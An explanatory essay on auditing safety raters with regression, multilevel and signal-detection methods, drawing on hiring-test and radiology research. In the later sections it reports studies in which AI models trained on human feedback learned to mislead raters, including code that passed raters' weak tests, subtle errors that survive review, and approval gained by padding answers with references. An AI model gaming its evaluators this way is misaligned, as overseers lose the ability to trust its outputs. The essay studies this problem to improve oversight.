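Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, describe the usual order of comparison. The auditor first checks whether equation 3 explains significantly more of the variation in $Y$ than equation 1. If it doesn't, there is no evidence of differential prediction and the analysis stops. If it does, the auditor compares equation 3 with equation 2 to see whether the slopes differ. If they don't, the auditor compares equation 2 with equation 1 to test the intercepts. The auditor tests slopes before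 intercepts because the gap between lines that aren't parallel varies with the label, so no single number describes it.

When only the intercepts differ, the same score corresponds to more harm from one rater than from the other, and the gap is constant across the scale. Rater H is an example, and the developer can correct H's scores by adding ten points. When the slopes differ, an extra point from one rater corresponds to a larger change in harm than an extra point from the other. A shallow slope can mean that a rater judges poorly or that the rater spreads the scores out. Someone who doubled the distance of each of G's scores from 50 would have half of G's slope and the same correlation. For scores on a scale, the auditor should therefore read the slope together with the correlation.

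### Raters A and B

Raters A and B gave yes-or-no labels, so $X$ is 1 for a flagged item and 0 for a passed one. $Y$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. The intercept is the share of passed items that are harmful, and the slope is the share of flagged items that are harmful minus the intercept.

| | Harmful among passed items (intercept) | Harmful among flagged items | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
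| Rater A | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rater B | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| One line for both | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A developer who used one line for both raters would treat every flag as 57% likely to be right, which is too low for A and too high for B. If the developer removed every post with an estimated chance of harm above 50%, they would remove all 300 posts that B flagged, 160 of which are harmless.

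The three equations explain 33.5%, 33.6% and 36.1% of the variation in the truth. Separate intercepts alone add almost nothing. Equation 2 even puts B's line slightly below A's, by 0.02, when the items B passes are three times as likely to be harmful as those A passes. This happens because the equation forces both raters to have the same slope. Equation 3 removes that restriction and gives B an intercept 0.06 higher than A's and a slope 0.28 lower. An auditor who tested only the intercepts would have found no significant difference between two very different raters. (Both raters labelled the same items, so the 2,000 labels are not independent, and the significance tests need to allow for this.)

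When the criterion is a yes-or-no fact, auditors often prefer *logistic regression*, because a straight line with several predictors can produce probabilities below zero or above one. Logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = b_0 + b_1X$$

The items A flagged have odds of harm of 180 to 80, or 2.25, and the items A passed have odds of 20 to 720, or about 0.028. The odds are therefore 81 times as high when A flags an item. The logistic slope is the logarithm of 81, which is 4.39. For B, the odds are 9.3 times as high and the slope is 2.23.

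The linear and logistic slopes can rank raters differently. This happens with raters D and E from the example of selective checking, where E flagged only the most blatant cases. When the truth about all their items is known, D has the higher linear slope (0.60 against 0.51), but E has the higher logistic slope (3.21 against 2.77). D and E differ both in how readily they flag an item and in how well they judge, and neither slope completely separates these two differences.

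### Predicting the truth or predicting the label

All these regressions predict the truth from the label, which is the direction a developer needs, because they have the label and want to know the truth. But the line depends on the items as well as the rater. In the queue where only 2% of items are harmful, A's linear slope drops from 0.67 to 0.15, even though A is just as accurate there.

An auditor who wants to describe the rater can reverse the regression and predict the label from the truth. The intercept is the share of harmless items that the rater flags, and the slope is the sensitivity minus that share. A's intercept is 0.1 and A's slope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. B's intercept is 0.2 and B's slope is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. These figures stay the same in the 2% queue if the raters are just as accurate there. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out this reversed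 regression line in the 1970s, almost as an aside, and that Cleary had ignored it.

The logistic slope is the same in both directions. It is also the same in both queues. In the 2% queue, A's odds are 18 to 98 for flagged items and 2 to 882 for passed ones, and the first is again 81 times the second. The slope is therefore useful for comparing raters whose queues contain different amounts of harm. But to decide what to do with a flagged post, a developer needs the probability of harm, which also depends on the intercept, and the intercept changes with the queue. Two equally good raters in different queues will therefore usually have different prediction lines, a conflict that a later section discusses.

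### Hundreds of raters

A labelling project may have several hundred raters and only about 50 checked items for each. If the auditor fits a separate line for every rater, many of the steepest and shallowest slopes will be due to chance.

The National Academies faced a similar problem with the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that US employment services gave to job seekers. They had 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 non-minority employees, that related test scores to a criterion, usually a supervisor's rating. The slopes for the two groups differed significantly in only two studies, fewer than the three or four expected by chance at the significance level they used. But the slope was steeper for non-minority employees in 47 of the 72, and the average difference was significantly above zero. Most of the studies were too small to detect this difference on their own, and it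 became clear only when the researchers analyzed them together.

A *multilevel model* applies the same idea to raters by estimating all their lines at once. For item $i$ and rater $j$,

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_i=1)}{P(Y_i=0)} = (\beta_0 + u_{0j}) + (\beta_1 + u_{1j})X_{ij}$$

The typical rater has intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$, and $u_{0j}$ and $u_{1j}$ are rater $j$'s departures from them. The model treats these departures as normally distributed around zero and estimates their spread. The standard deviation of the slopes, $\tau$, measures how much raters' slopes differ beyond chance. If $\tau$ is close to zero, labels from different raters raise the odds of harm by about the same factor.

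The model also pulls each rater's slope towards the average, and it pulls harder when the rater has few checked items. If $\hat{b}_j$ is the slope from the rater's own labels and $s_j$ is its standard error, the adjusted slope is approximately

$$\beta_1 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}\,(\hat{b}_j-\beta_1)$$

Suppose the average slope is 3 and $\tau$ is 0.8. The table shows the adjusted slopes for A and B on the full 1,000 items, and what they would be if A and B had made mistakes at the same rates on only 50.

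| | Slope from own labels | Adjusted slope, 50 items | Adjusted slope, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4.39 | 3.44 | 4.26 |
| Rater B | 2.23 | 2.61 | 2.27 |

With 50 items, the model reduces the gap between the raters from 2.2 to 0.8. This adjustment is sensible because A would have missed just one harmful item, and a second miss would have lowered A's slope considerably. But it also makes a truly bad rater with few checked items look ordinary, so an unremarkable adjusted slope doesn't show that a rater is reliable. The assumption that slopes follow a bell curve can also be wrong. If most raters are careful and a few click at random, the few will form a separate cluster with slopes near zero, and the model will pull their slopes towards those of the careful raters.

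When several raters label the same item, the equation above treats one fact about that item as several independent outcomes. The auditor can avoid this by predicting the label from the truth:

$$\ln\frac{P(X_{ij}=1)}{P(X_{ij}=0)} = (\alpha_0 + a_{0j}) + (\alpha_1 + a_{1j})Y_i + d_i$$

The new term $d_i$ is high for items that every rater is inclined to flag and low for items that look innocent. If the raters' batches overlap, the model can use this term to distinguish a rater who had a hard batch from one who judges badly. The auditor can add terms for kinds of content in the same way.

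### Meade and Tonidandel's objections

Psychologists have long disagreed about what a difference between two lines proves. Meade and Tonidandel (2010), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, argue that such a difference does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the test. According to *June '10 IOP Part II* (2010), a hiring-test blog's summary of the debate, they distinguish differential prediction from *measurement bias*, in which the test itself is at fault, and name three other things that can make the lines differ.

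A biased criterion can lower a rater's slope even when the rater is no less accurate. Suppose A is just as accurate on Spanish posts as on English ones, but the specialists who supply the correct answers miss a quarter of the harmful Spanish posts. A's slope on Spanish posts will be 0.50 instead of 0.67. College grades have a similar problem because some students choose easier courses. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) cites work by Young, who adjusted grades for course difficulty and could then predict them more accurately.

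Another is random error in the test. Aguinis and Culpepper derive its effect by writing each score as a true score plus random error. If the line for true scores has intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$, the line for observed scores has

$$b_1 = \beta_1\rho + \nu, \qquad b_0 = \beta_0 + (\beta_1 - b_1)\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of the scores, $\mu$ is their average, and $\nu$ is the effect of anything left out of the regression that is related to both the true score and the criterion. Suppose a rater's scores have a reliability of 0.8 and are right on average for two kinds of content, one with an average harm of 60 and the other with an average of 40. With nothing left out, both slopes are 0.8, but the intercepts are 12 and 8. A score of 50 then predicts a harm of 52 for the first kind and 48 for the second, although the rater treats both alike. A 50 in the more harmful category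 is more likely to be an accidental underestimate, and a 50 in the other category an accidental overestimate. Aguinis and Culpepper report that in an earlier analysis of college data, nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences stopped being significant once the researchers allowed for random error in the test scores.

The remaining cause is an omitted variable, $\nu$, such as the difficulty of a rater's batch. If the auditor adds a good measure of that difficulty to the regression, a difference between two equally skilled raters should largely disappear.

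Meade and Tonidandel also object to the statistical tests, because the slope test often misses real differences and the intercept test often finds false ones (a later section covers both problems). They recommend that researchers stop using the term "test bias", check for measurement bias as well as differential prediction, and compare the groups' average scores on both the test and the criterion before running a regression. They warn that eliminating differential prediction may be impossible in some cases and undesirable in others.

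*Conceptual and Technical Issues in Conducting and Interpreting Differential Prediction Analyses* (Sackett and Bobko, 2010) was one of several replies in the same journal. Critics doubted that ordinary practitioners could carry out the recommended analyses, and they disliked having a fixed procedure for every situation. Some pointed out that the methods suit tests with many questions better than a single overall rating. That matters for labels because a rater often gives a post just one mark, so the auditor has no separate answers to examine. Others asked how researchers decide who belongs to which group. Cleary had to work partly from photographs of college classes, whereas a labelling team normally knows exactly who gave each label. Meade and Tonidandel accepted several of the criticisms but still thought the field should reconsider Cleary's method.

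When applied to labels, most of their objections concern what the auditor can conclude about the rater. A developer who knows that 69% of A's flags and 47% of B's are correct should treat the two raters' flags differently, regardless of whether B is careless, badly trained or stuck with the hardest posts. The cause matters when someone wants to retrain B or predict how B will do on other work. A biased criterion is a more serious problem because it makes the predictions wrong, and a developer who acted on them would discount good labels.

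Sackett later took up a related dispute over what the method had found. Decades of research on hiring tests had reported equal slopes but different intercepts, which made predictions too high for minority groups. Aguinis and colleagues used simulations to argue that the method's statistical weaknesses could have produced this pattern. Dahlke (2019), in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, a dissertation that Sackett co-supervised, developed measures of the size of the differences and concluded that the older findings hold up. Dahlke and Sackett's *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2022) again found small differences that mostly favoured minority groups.

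Aguinis and Culpepper reply that even a small average difference matters to an applicant who was rejected because of it. An auditor of raters still has good reason to report the size of a difference, because with enough labels even a trivial one becomes statistically significant.

### Testing predictions on new items

Aguinis and Culpepper propose choosing between the three equations by how well each predicts people whose data played no part in fitting it. The researcher estimates the coefficients on one set of people, uses them to predict the criterion for another set, and adds up the squared prediction errors to get $RSS$. For $n$ people in the second set, the misfit is

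$$-2LL = n\left(\ln 2\pi + \ln\frac{RSS}{n} + 1\right)$$

and the equation with the lowest misfit wins. An unnecessary coefficient tends to do badly on this test, because it has adapted to accidents in the first set that the second set does not share. When there is no second set, a researcher can use the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which takes the misfit in the original data and adds two points for every quantity the model estimates. In large samples, the AIC approximates the misfit on new data.

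They tried both methods on simulated data with ten combinations of slope and intercept differences, in samples of 1,000 and 5,000 people. The two methods generally selected the same equation. With 1,000 people, both selected equation 2 when the slopes differed by less than 0.05, because a difference that small was not worth estimating. However, all ten combinations included some difference between the groups, so the simulation does not show how often the methods find a difference where none exists. In theory, the AIC will select equation 2 over a correct equation 1 about 16% of the time in a large sample, so it is more prone to false alarms than a conventional significance test with its 5% limit.

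Aguinis and Culpepper then used the AIC on college grades, comparing Black and white students in 247 entering classes and Latino and white students in 264. Equation 3 came out best and equation 1 worst in every class. This is surprising because the classes averaged about 1,300 students, not much larger than the samples for which equation 2 had often come out best in the simulation. Either the slopes differed substantially in all 511 comparisons, or something in the data or the calculation favoured the largest equation. Predictions for students left out of the fitting would be stronger evidence, but Aguinis and Culpepper reported only the AIC for the colleges.

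For raters A and B, the logistic versions of the three equations have AICs of about 1,387, 1,387 and 1,337, so separate slopes are clearly better by this measure. To run the test on new data, the auditor should split the sample by item, so that the same post never appears in both parts. If the developer wants to know whether this month's lines will still predict well next month, testing on later items is better than splitting at random.

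A developer can also use the test to decide whether separate lines are worth fitting. In the original 1,000 items, separate lines reduce the average squared error from 0.106 to 0.102, or about 4%. The gain would be even smaller on new items if each rater had only a few dozen checked labels. But separate lines can change decisions about some items even when the average gain is small. For the 300 posts that B flagged, they lower the estimated chance of being harmful from 57% to 47%.

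## Skill and threshold: two reasons why raters differ

The regression lines show that B's flags deserve less trust than A's, but not why. B may be worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, or may flag posts on weaker evidence. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to radar operators, doctors and police officers.

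### Impressions and thresholds

In this theory, each item gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. The impression is noisy, so a harmless joke may look alarming and a real threat may look mild. The rater flags the item if the impression is stronger than some level, called the *threshold*. Harmful items make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from harmful and harmless items overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains the same problem for airport screeners.

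*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes methods developed at a large technology company, applies the theory to people who label posts as bullying, with an expert's decisions as the criterion. The model assumes that impressions of harmless posts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of harmful posts follow a curve of the same width, centred on $d'$ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The distance $d'$ is the rater's skill. For a rater with threshold $t$,

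$$\text{specificity} = \Phi(t), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d'-t)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An auditor who knows a rater's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity}), \qquad d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})$$

Rater A has a skill of 2.56 and a threshold of 1.28. Rater B has a skill of 1.37 and a threshold of 0.84, so B judges less well and flags on weaker evidence than A. Raters D and E, whom the linear and logistic slopes ranked in opposite orders, have similar skills (1.68 for D and 1.48 for E) but very different thresholds (0.84 for D and 2.33 for E).

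A rater with a high enough threshold flags nothing, so they catch no harmful items and raise no false alarms. As they lower the threshold, the first items they flag are mostly harmful, and the hit rate (also called sensitivity) climbs quickly. Later, most of the harmful items left are hard to spot, so lowering the threshold further mainly adds false alarms. Once the rater flags everything, both rates are 100%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and a skilled rater's curve bows above it. Changing the threshold moves a rater along the curve, while greater skill lifts the whole curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful item makes a stronger impression on the rater than a random harmless one, which is 97% for A and 83% for B.

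### Two raters with equal skill

Suppose raters J and K both have a skill of 2. J has a threshold of 1, and K, who demands more evidence, has a threshold of 1.5.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 20% of items are harmful | Accuracy if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater J | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Rater K | 69% | 93% | 88% | 81% |

An auditor who compared the accuracy of K and J would prefer K in one queue and J in the other, although the two are equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) warns of the same problem in AI models that assess damage to buildings. If a test contains many badly damaged buildings, a model that starts reporting severe damage more often can score higher without getting better at recognising it.

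The better threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In 1,000 items of which 200 are harmful, J misses 32 harmful items and raises 127 false alarms, while K misses 62 and raises 53. If all mistakes are equally bad, K does better. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, J does better, because J's mistakes are then as bad as about 250 false alarms and K's as bad as about 300. *Fairness On The Ground* gives the general rule. When a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the rater should flag any item whose chance of being harmful is above $1/(1+c)$. For $c=4$ this threshold is 20%, which is J's threshold in this queue. K's threshold is about 40%, which would be right if a miss were only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

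### Radiologists and pneumonia

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used real decisions to separate skill from threshold. They studied 3,199 radiologists who read 4.7 million chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so assignment was close to random among patients who came to the same place at similar times. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but were only weakly related to how often the patient's radiologist diagnosed it.

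They counted a case as missed if a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and received one between 12 hours and ten days later. They could not count false alarms, because antibiotics often make it impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia in the first place. (Moderation teams usually have the opposite gap, since they check what raters flag and not what they pass.)

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. For each additional percentage point of patients diagnosed, the share missed was 0.29 points higher. This could not happen if doctors differed only in their thresholds, as much earlier research had assumed. Each extra diagnosis would then either catch a real case, which removes a miss, or go to a healthy patient, which leaves the number of misses unchanged, so the share missed would fall by between zero and one point. The radiologists who diagnosed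 more patients must therefore, on the whole, have been less skilled.

Uneven assignment of patients could produce the same pattern. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* points out that a radiologist who received sicker patients would both diagnose more and miss more. But the increase was slightly larger, at 0.34 points, in the 44 hospital systems where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists. It also stayed well above zero whichever patient characteristics Chan and colleagues adjusted for.

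An auditor can use the same reasoning to compare two raters without assuming bell curves. B flagged 40 more items than A and still missed 40 more harmful ones, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't always identify the cause. K flagged fewer items than J and missed more harmful ones, which could come from a difference in threshold, skill or both.

To measure how much skill mattered, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's true condition. They defined skill as the correlation between the signal and the condition. Skill averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, the radiologists acted as if missing a case were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

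The researchers then simulated giving every radiologist average skill while leaving each one's view of how serious each type of error is unchanged. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead gave every radiologist the same view and left skill unchanged, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29%, with no significant effect on miss rates.

These percentages depend more on the model than the basic finding does. For example, the model assumes bell-shaped signals, and it can't distinguish a radiologist who worries unusually little about missed cases from one who is overconfident. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2026) review research on doctors' decisions and treat beliefs, incentives and time pressure as separate influences. The count of missed cases also omits patients who later went to a hospital outside the VHA, but the main results held when Chan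 and colleagues looked only at patients who relied heavily on the VHA.

### Why less skilled readers may flag more

A reader who can't rule a disease out may be right to diagnose it if missing it would be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose 20% of items are harmful and a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm. A rater should then flag any item with more than a one in nine chance of being harmful. A rater with a skill of 2 can confidently clear most of the harmless items, and does best by flagging 39% of the queue. A rater with a skill of 1 is left with many more doubtful items, and does best by flagging 64%. The less skilled rater still misses more harmful items, 23 per 1,000 items rated compared with 18. These raters show the same pattern as the radiologists, even though each uses the best threshold for their skill.

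If a manager told the less skilled rater to also flag only 39% of items, the rater would miss 61 harmful items instead of 23. There would be fewer false alarms, but the total cost would rise from about 650 to 740. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found in simulations that a single threshold for all radiologists would have done more harm than good, and that even the best threshold for each radiologist would have helped only a little. Raising the skill of the weakest radiologists helped far more. In *Missed diagnoses*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Gentzkow said it takes "a very good doctor to know when not to do things".

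The pattern can reverse when harm is rare. If only 2% of items are harmful and the costs are unchanged, the rater with a skill of 1 should flag 1.2% of items and the rater with a skill of 2 should flag 3.8%. The less skilled rater's impressions are so vague that they seldom raise the estimated risk from 2% to above one in nine. An auditor therefore can't judge skill from the number of flags alone.

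*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, a small medical study, fits the more familiar pattern. It compares six examiners who judged whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. The two least skilled, at 0.97 and 0.83, were also the only two whose thresholds leaned towards calling a growth malignant. With only six examiners, this could easily be a coincidence.

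### From radiologists to safety raters

Chan and colleagues give three conditions for using their method elsewhere. Cases must reach the decision-makers more or less at random, the decision-makers must be trying to match their decisions to some fact, and that fact must become known after at least one of the possible decisions.

Labelling teams can meet the assignment condition better than a hospital can, because they can give several raters the same items. Even if specialists check only flagged items, a rater who flags more of the shared items than another rater but catches fewer harmful ones must be less skilled. If specialists also check a random sample of passed items, the auditor can estimate each rater's skill and threshold.

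Even when raters' work overlaps, the assumed bell curves can be wrong. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns that impressions often vary more when the thing people are looking for is present. Suppose impressions of harmful posts average 2 but vary one and a half times as much as impressions of harmless ones. A rater who only raised their threshold from 1 to 2 would then appear to improve in skill from 1.67 to 2.00. Auditors can detect this by asking raters how confident they are, for instance on a six-point scale. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* explains that each cut-off on such a scale gives another point on the ROC curve, while a yes-or-no label gives only one.

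*Fairness On The Ground* describes a different weakness, which is that two bell curves can't properly describe a mix of obviously harmful, obviously harmless and truly ambiguous posts. A low $d'$ can also mean that the posts were hard or that the rater was rushing. Comparing raters on the same posts can show whether the difficulty of the posts was the cause.

The method has a deeper problem when people dispute what counts as harm, because raters and the auditor may be trying to detect different things. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 350 conversations with a chatbot, each labelled by 123 raters and by safety experts. The experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. A rater who perfectly applied the majority's view of harm would look unskilled when checked against the experts.

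Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, show that the choice of criterion can change which groups of raters score worst. They used ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4, and tested whether a higher rating from each demographic group meant that an image was more likely to be unsafe. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters scored worst when trained experts decided which images were unsafe, but groups of Black raters scored worst when the other raters decided, although each group's own ratings were the same in both comparisons. Mishra and colleagues say that developers should not use such scores to exclude groups, and recommend looking at the items behind a low score.

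*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fitted a set of simple rules to each DICES rater's labels to find out what the rater was responding to, then compared these rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels. A rule might predict "unsafe" whenever a user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. Some raters had judged what the user wrote, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Demographic groups also differed in ways that may reflect their values.

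Any of these can lower a rater's measured skill, but only misreading the task is clearly a mistake. Training can correct it, and a clearer policy can settle the ambiguous cases. If raters differ in their values, the developer has to decide whose views the labels should represent. The auditor can't always tell from the rules which of these applies, because the rules describe what raters react to but not why. Oesterling and colleagues also appear to have kept 19 raters whom the dataset's creators had flagged for poor quality, so careless labelling may explain some of the differences.

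### What recalibration can correct

If K gives each item a score, the developer can lower the cut-off for those scores and get exactly J's results, with a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment for AI models that label toxic comments. With its own cut-off, Anthropic's Haiku flagged 22.3% of 1.25 million comments, including 65% of the toxic ones and 19% of the rest, which implies that only about 8% of the comments were toxic by the reference labels. To compare labellers more fairly, the researchers also set cut-offs so that each labeller flagged as many comments as the reference labels did.

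Yes-or-no labels don't allow this, because a developer can't tell which of the items K passed were close to the threshold. The developer can still attach the right probability to each label. When 20% of items are harmful, an item has a 57% chance of being harmful if J flags it and a 72% chance if K does. An item that J passes has about a 5% chance of being harmful, compared with 8% for one that K passes. For future labels, the developer can ask K to lower the threshold for flagging. *Fairness On The Ground* cites psychological research in which people changed their thresholds when they had an incentive to.

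These corrections work only while the threshold stays the same. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, such increases come mainly from a change in threshold, with little change in skill. A correction based on a test set in which half the items are harmful may therefore fail in a live queue where harm is rare. Thresholds can also vary with the kind of content, a problem that rating-scale models treat as severity.

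Recalibration cannot supply information that the rater never picked up. To match J's sensitivity of 84%, a rater with a skill of 1 has to wrongly flag half of all harmless items, while J flags 16%. If the rater raises the threshold to match J's false-alarm rate, sensitivity drops to 50%. The developer has to train the rater, find a better one or combine several raters' judgements. Averaging the scores of four such raters would raise the skill from 1 to 2 if their errors were independent. When Chan and colleagues simulated pairs of radiologists who pooled their signals, pooling closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. They regard that as an upper limit, because radiologists who work in the same place may make some of the same mistakes.

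## Weak raters and content that most people misjudge

A rater's skill can vary by subject. If someone's labels on medical advice predict the truth poorly, that person may be weak on every subject or mainly on this one. Or nearly everyone may misjudge medical advice. A developer can retrain or replace a weak rater, but a replacement will do no better on content that misleads everybody.

### Rater, content and interaction

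Suppose four raters each label the same 600 items, 200 from each of three kinds, and the auditor knows the right answers. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| | Insults | Medical advice | Long programs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater L | 80% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Rater M | 95% | 65% | 50% | 70% |
| Rater N | 70% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Rater P | 65% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| Average | 77.5% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |

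N is ten points worse than L on everything, and all four raters do badly on long programs. L, M and P have the same average, and the group does equally well on insults and medical advice. You can't tell from these averages that M is 30 points worse at rating medical advice than insults. On medical advice, M is even worse than N, the rater with the lowest average. A developer would get 95% of the labels right by sending the insults to M and the medical advice to P, but only 65% by doing the opposite.

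An auditor can separate these effects by writing the accuracy of rater $j$ on content $k$ as

$$p_{jk} = \mu + a_j + c_k + g_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the rater's average minus $\mu$, and $c_k$ is the content's average minus $\mu$. The *interaction* $g_{jk}$ is the remainder. For M on medical advice, the sum is 67.5 + 2.5 + 10 − 15 = 65. The interactions for L and N are all zero because their strengths and weaknesses match the group's.

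Auditors can add these terms to a multilevel model, which also allows for each item's difficulty. They need plenty of checked items. The 15-point gap between L and M on medical advice has a standard error of about 4 points with 200 items of each kind, but about 12 points with 25. With only 25, some raters in a pool of hundreds would seem to have a weak subject by chance. Accuracy depends on both a rater's skill and their threshold for flagging, so before sending M on a medical course, the auditor should check that M isn't just flagging medical advice too readily.

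Even without the right answers, an auditor might notice that M often disagrees with the others about medical advice. But if something lowered everyone's accuracy on long programs by 20 points, the differences in accuracy between raters would stay the same. The auditor can detect a weakness that all the raters share only by checking their labels against a criterion.

### When raters are wrong together

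*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), measured a shared weakness of this kind using small models of the time. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories, rewarding answers that a reward model scored highly. They trained another to write programs, rewarding those that passed two easy tests, because people checking programs tend to write only a few simple tests.

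The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% before the training to 58.5% after it on the answers, which is worse than guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programs. The models' accuracy had barely improved, but the raters approved their outputs more often.

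Error rates rose for 71% of the people judging answers and 90% of those judging programs, so a few gullible raters could not have produced this result. The raters also spent at least as long on the task as before. Some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote.

Comparing the raters with each other would not have revealed the problem. Raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. If each rater independently had the same chance of approving any wrong answer, two raters would have agreed on 52% of these answers before the training and 55% after it, so agreement would have risen slightly even though accuracy fell sharply. Under the same assumption, a majority vote of five raters would have approved 33% of the wrong answers before the training, fewer than a single rater, and 77% after it, more than a single rater.

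On the programming task, the raters' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the truth were the only thing their judgements had in common, two raters would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The rest must come from shared reactions to the programs, such as trusting code that passes a few simple tests.

It is less clear that ordinary training causes such errors. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments for being convincing but not for being correct. When they fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy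 from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. The original error rates still show how badly people judged those outputs, but they are poor evidence of how often normal training produces similar ones.

Training on human feedback is a more general reason to expect raters to share errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research written by AI models trained this way is likely to contain mistakes that human reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 110 of the 200, or 55%. If training then removes exactly the mistakes they caught, 10 obvious and 80 subtle ones remain. At the same catch rates, the reviewers would now catch only 25 of those 90, or 28%.

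### How accurate people are on different content

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online workers, who could search the web, to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers agreed with reference labels from more careful raters 75.1% of the time. The majority of the roughly five ratings per sentence agreed with those labels 80.6% of the time. If the workers had made independent mistakes and found every sentence equally difficult, a majority of five would have agreed with the labels about 90% of the time. Much of the shortfall probably comes from sentences that misled most of the people who checked them.

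The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was only 60.5% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority. On the remaining sentences, the figures work out to about 92% for the AI and 82% for the workers. This interaction resembles the one between M and P. The researchers raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by giving the 280 sentences to the workers and the rest to the AI.

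Technical content can be much harder to judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates an AI model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. People who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time, little better than chance. A written argument for the answer raised accuracy to 58.3%, and the model's own reasoning raised it to 60.4%.

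Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are better evidence that the explanations persuade than that they fail to inform, because acceptance rose more for correct answers than for wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, people accepted 75% of correct answers instead of 61%, and about 58% of wrong ones instead of 53%. The five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgements of them. In four of the study's five groups, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The fifth group, which saw arguments both for and against each answer, accepted about 47%.

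Putting in more effort does not always help raters judge better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people judge answers from GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. If most raters share this habit, a model can gain their approval by adding references.

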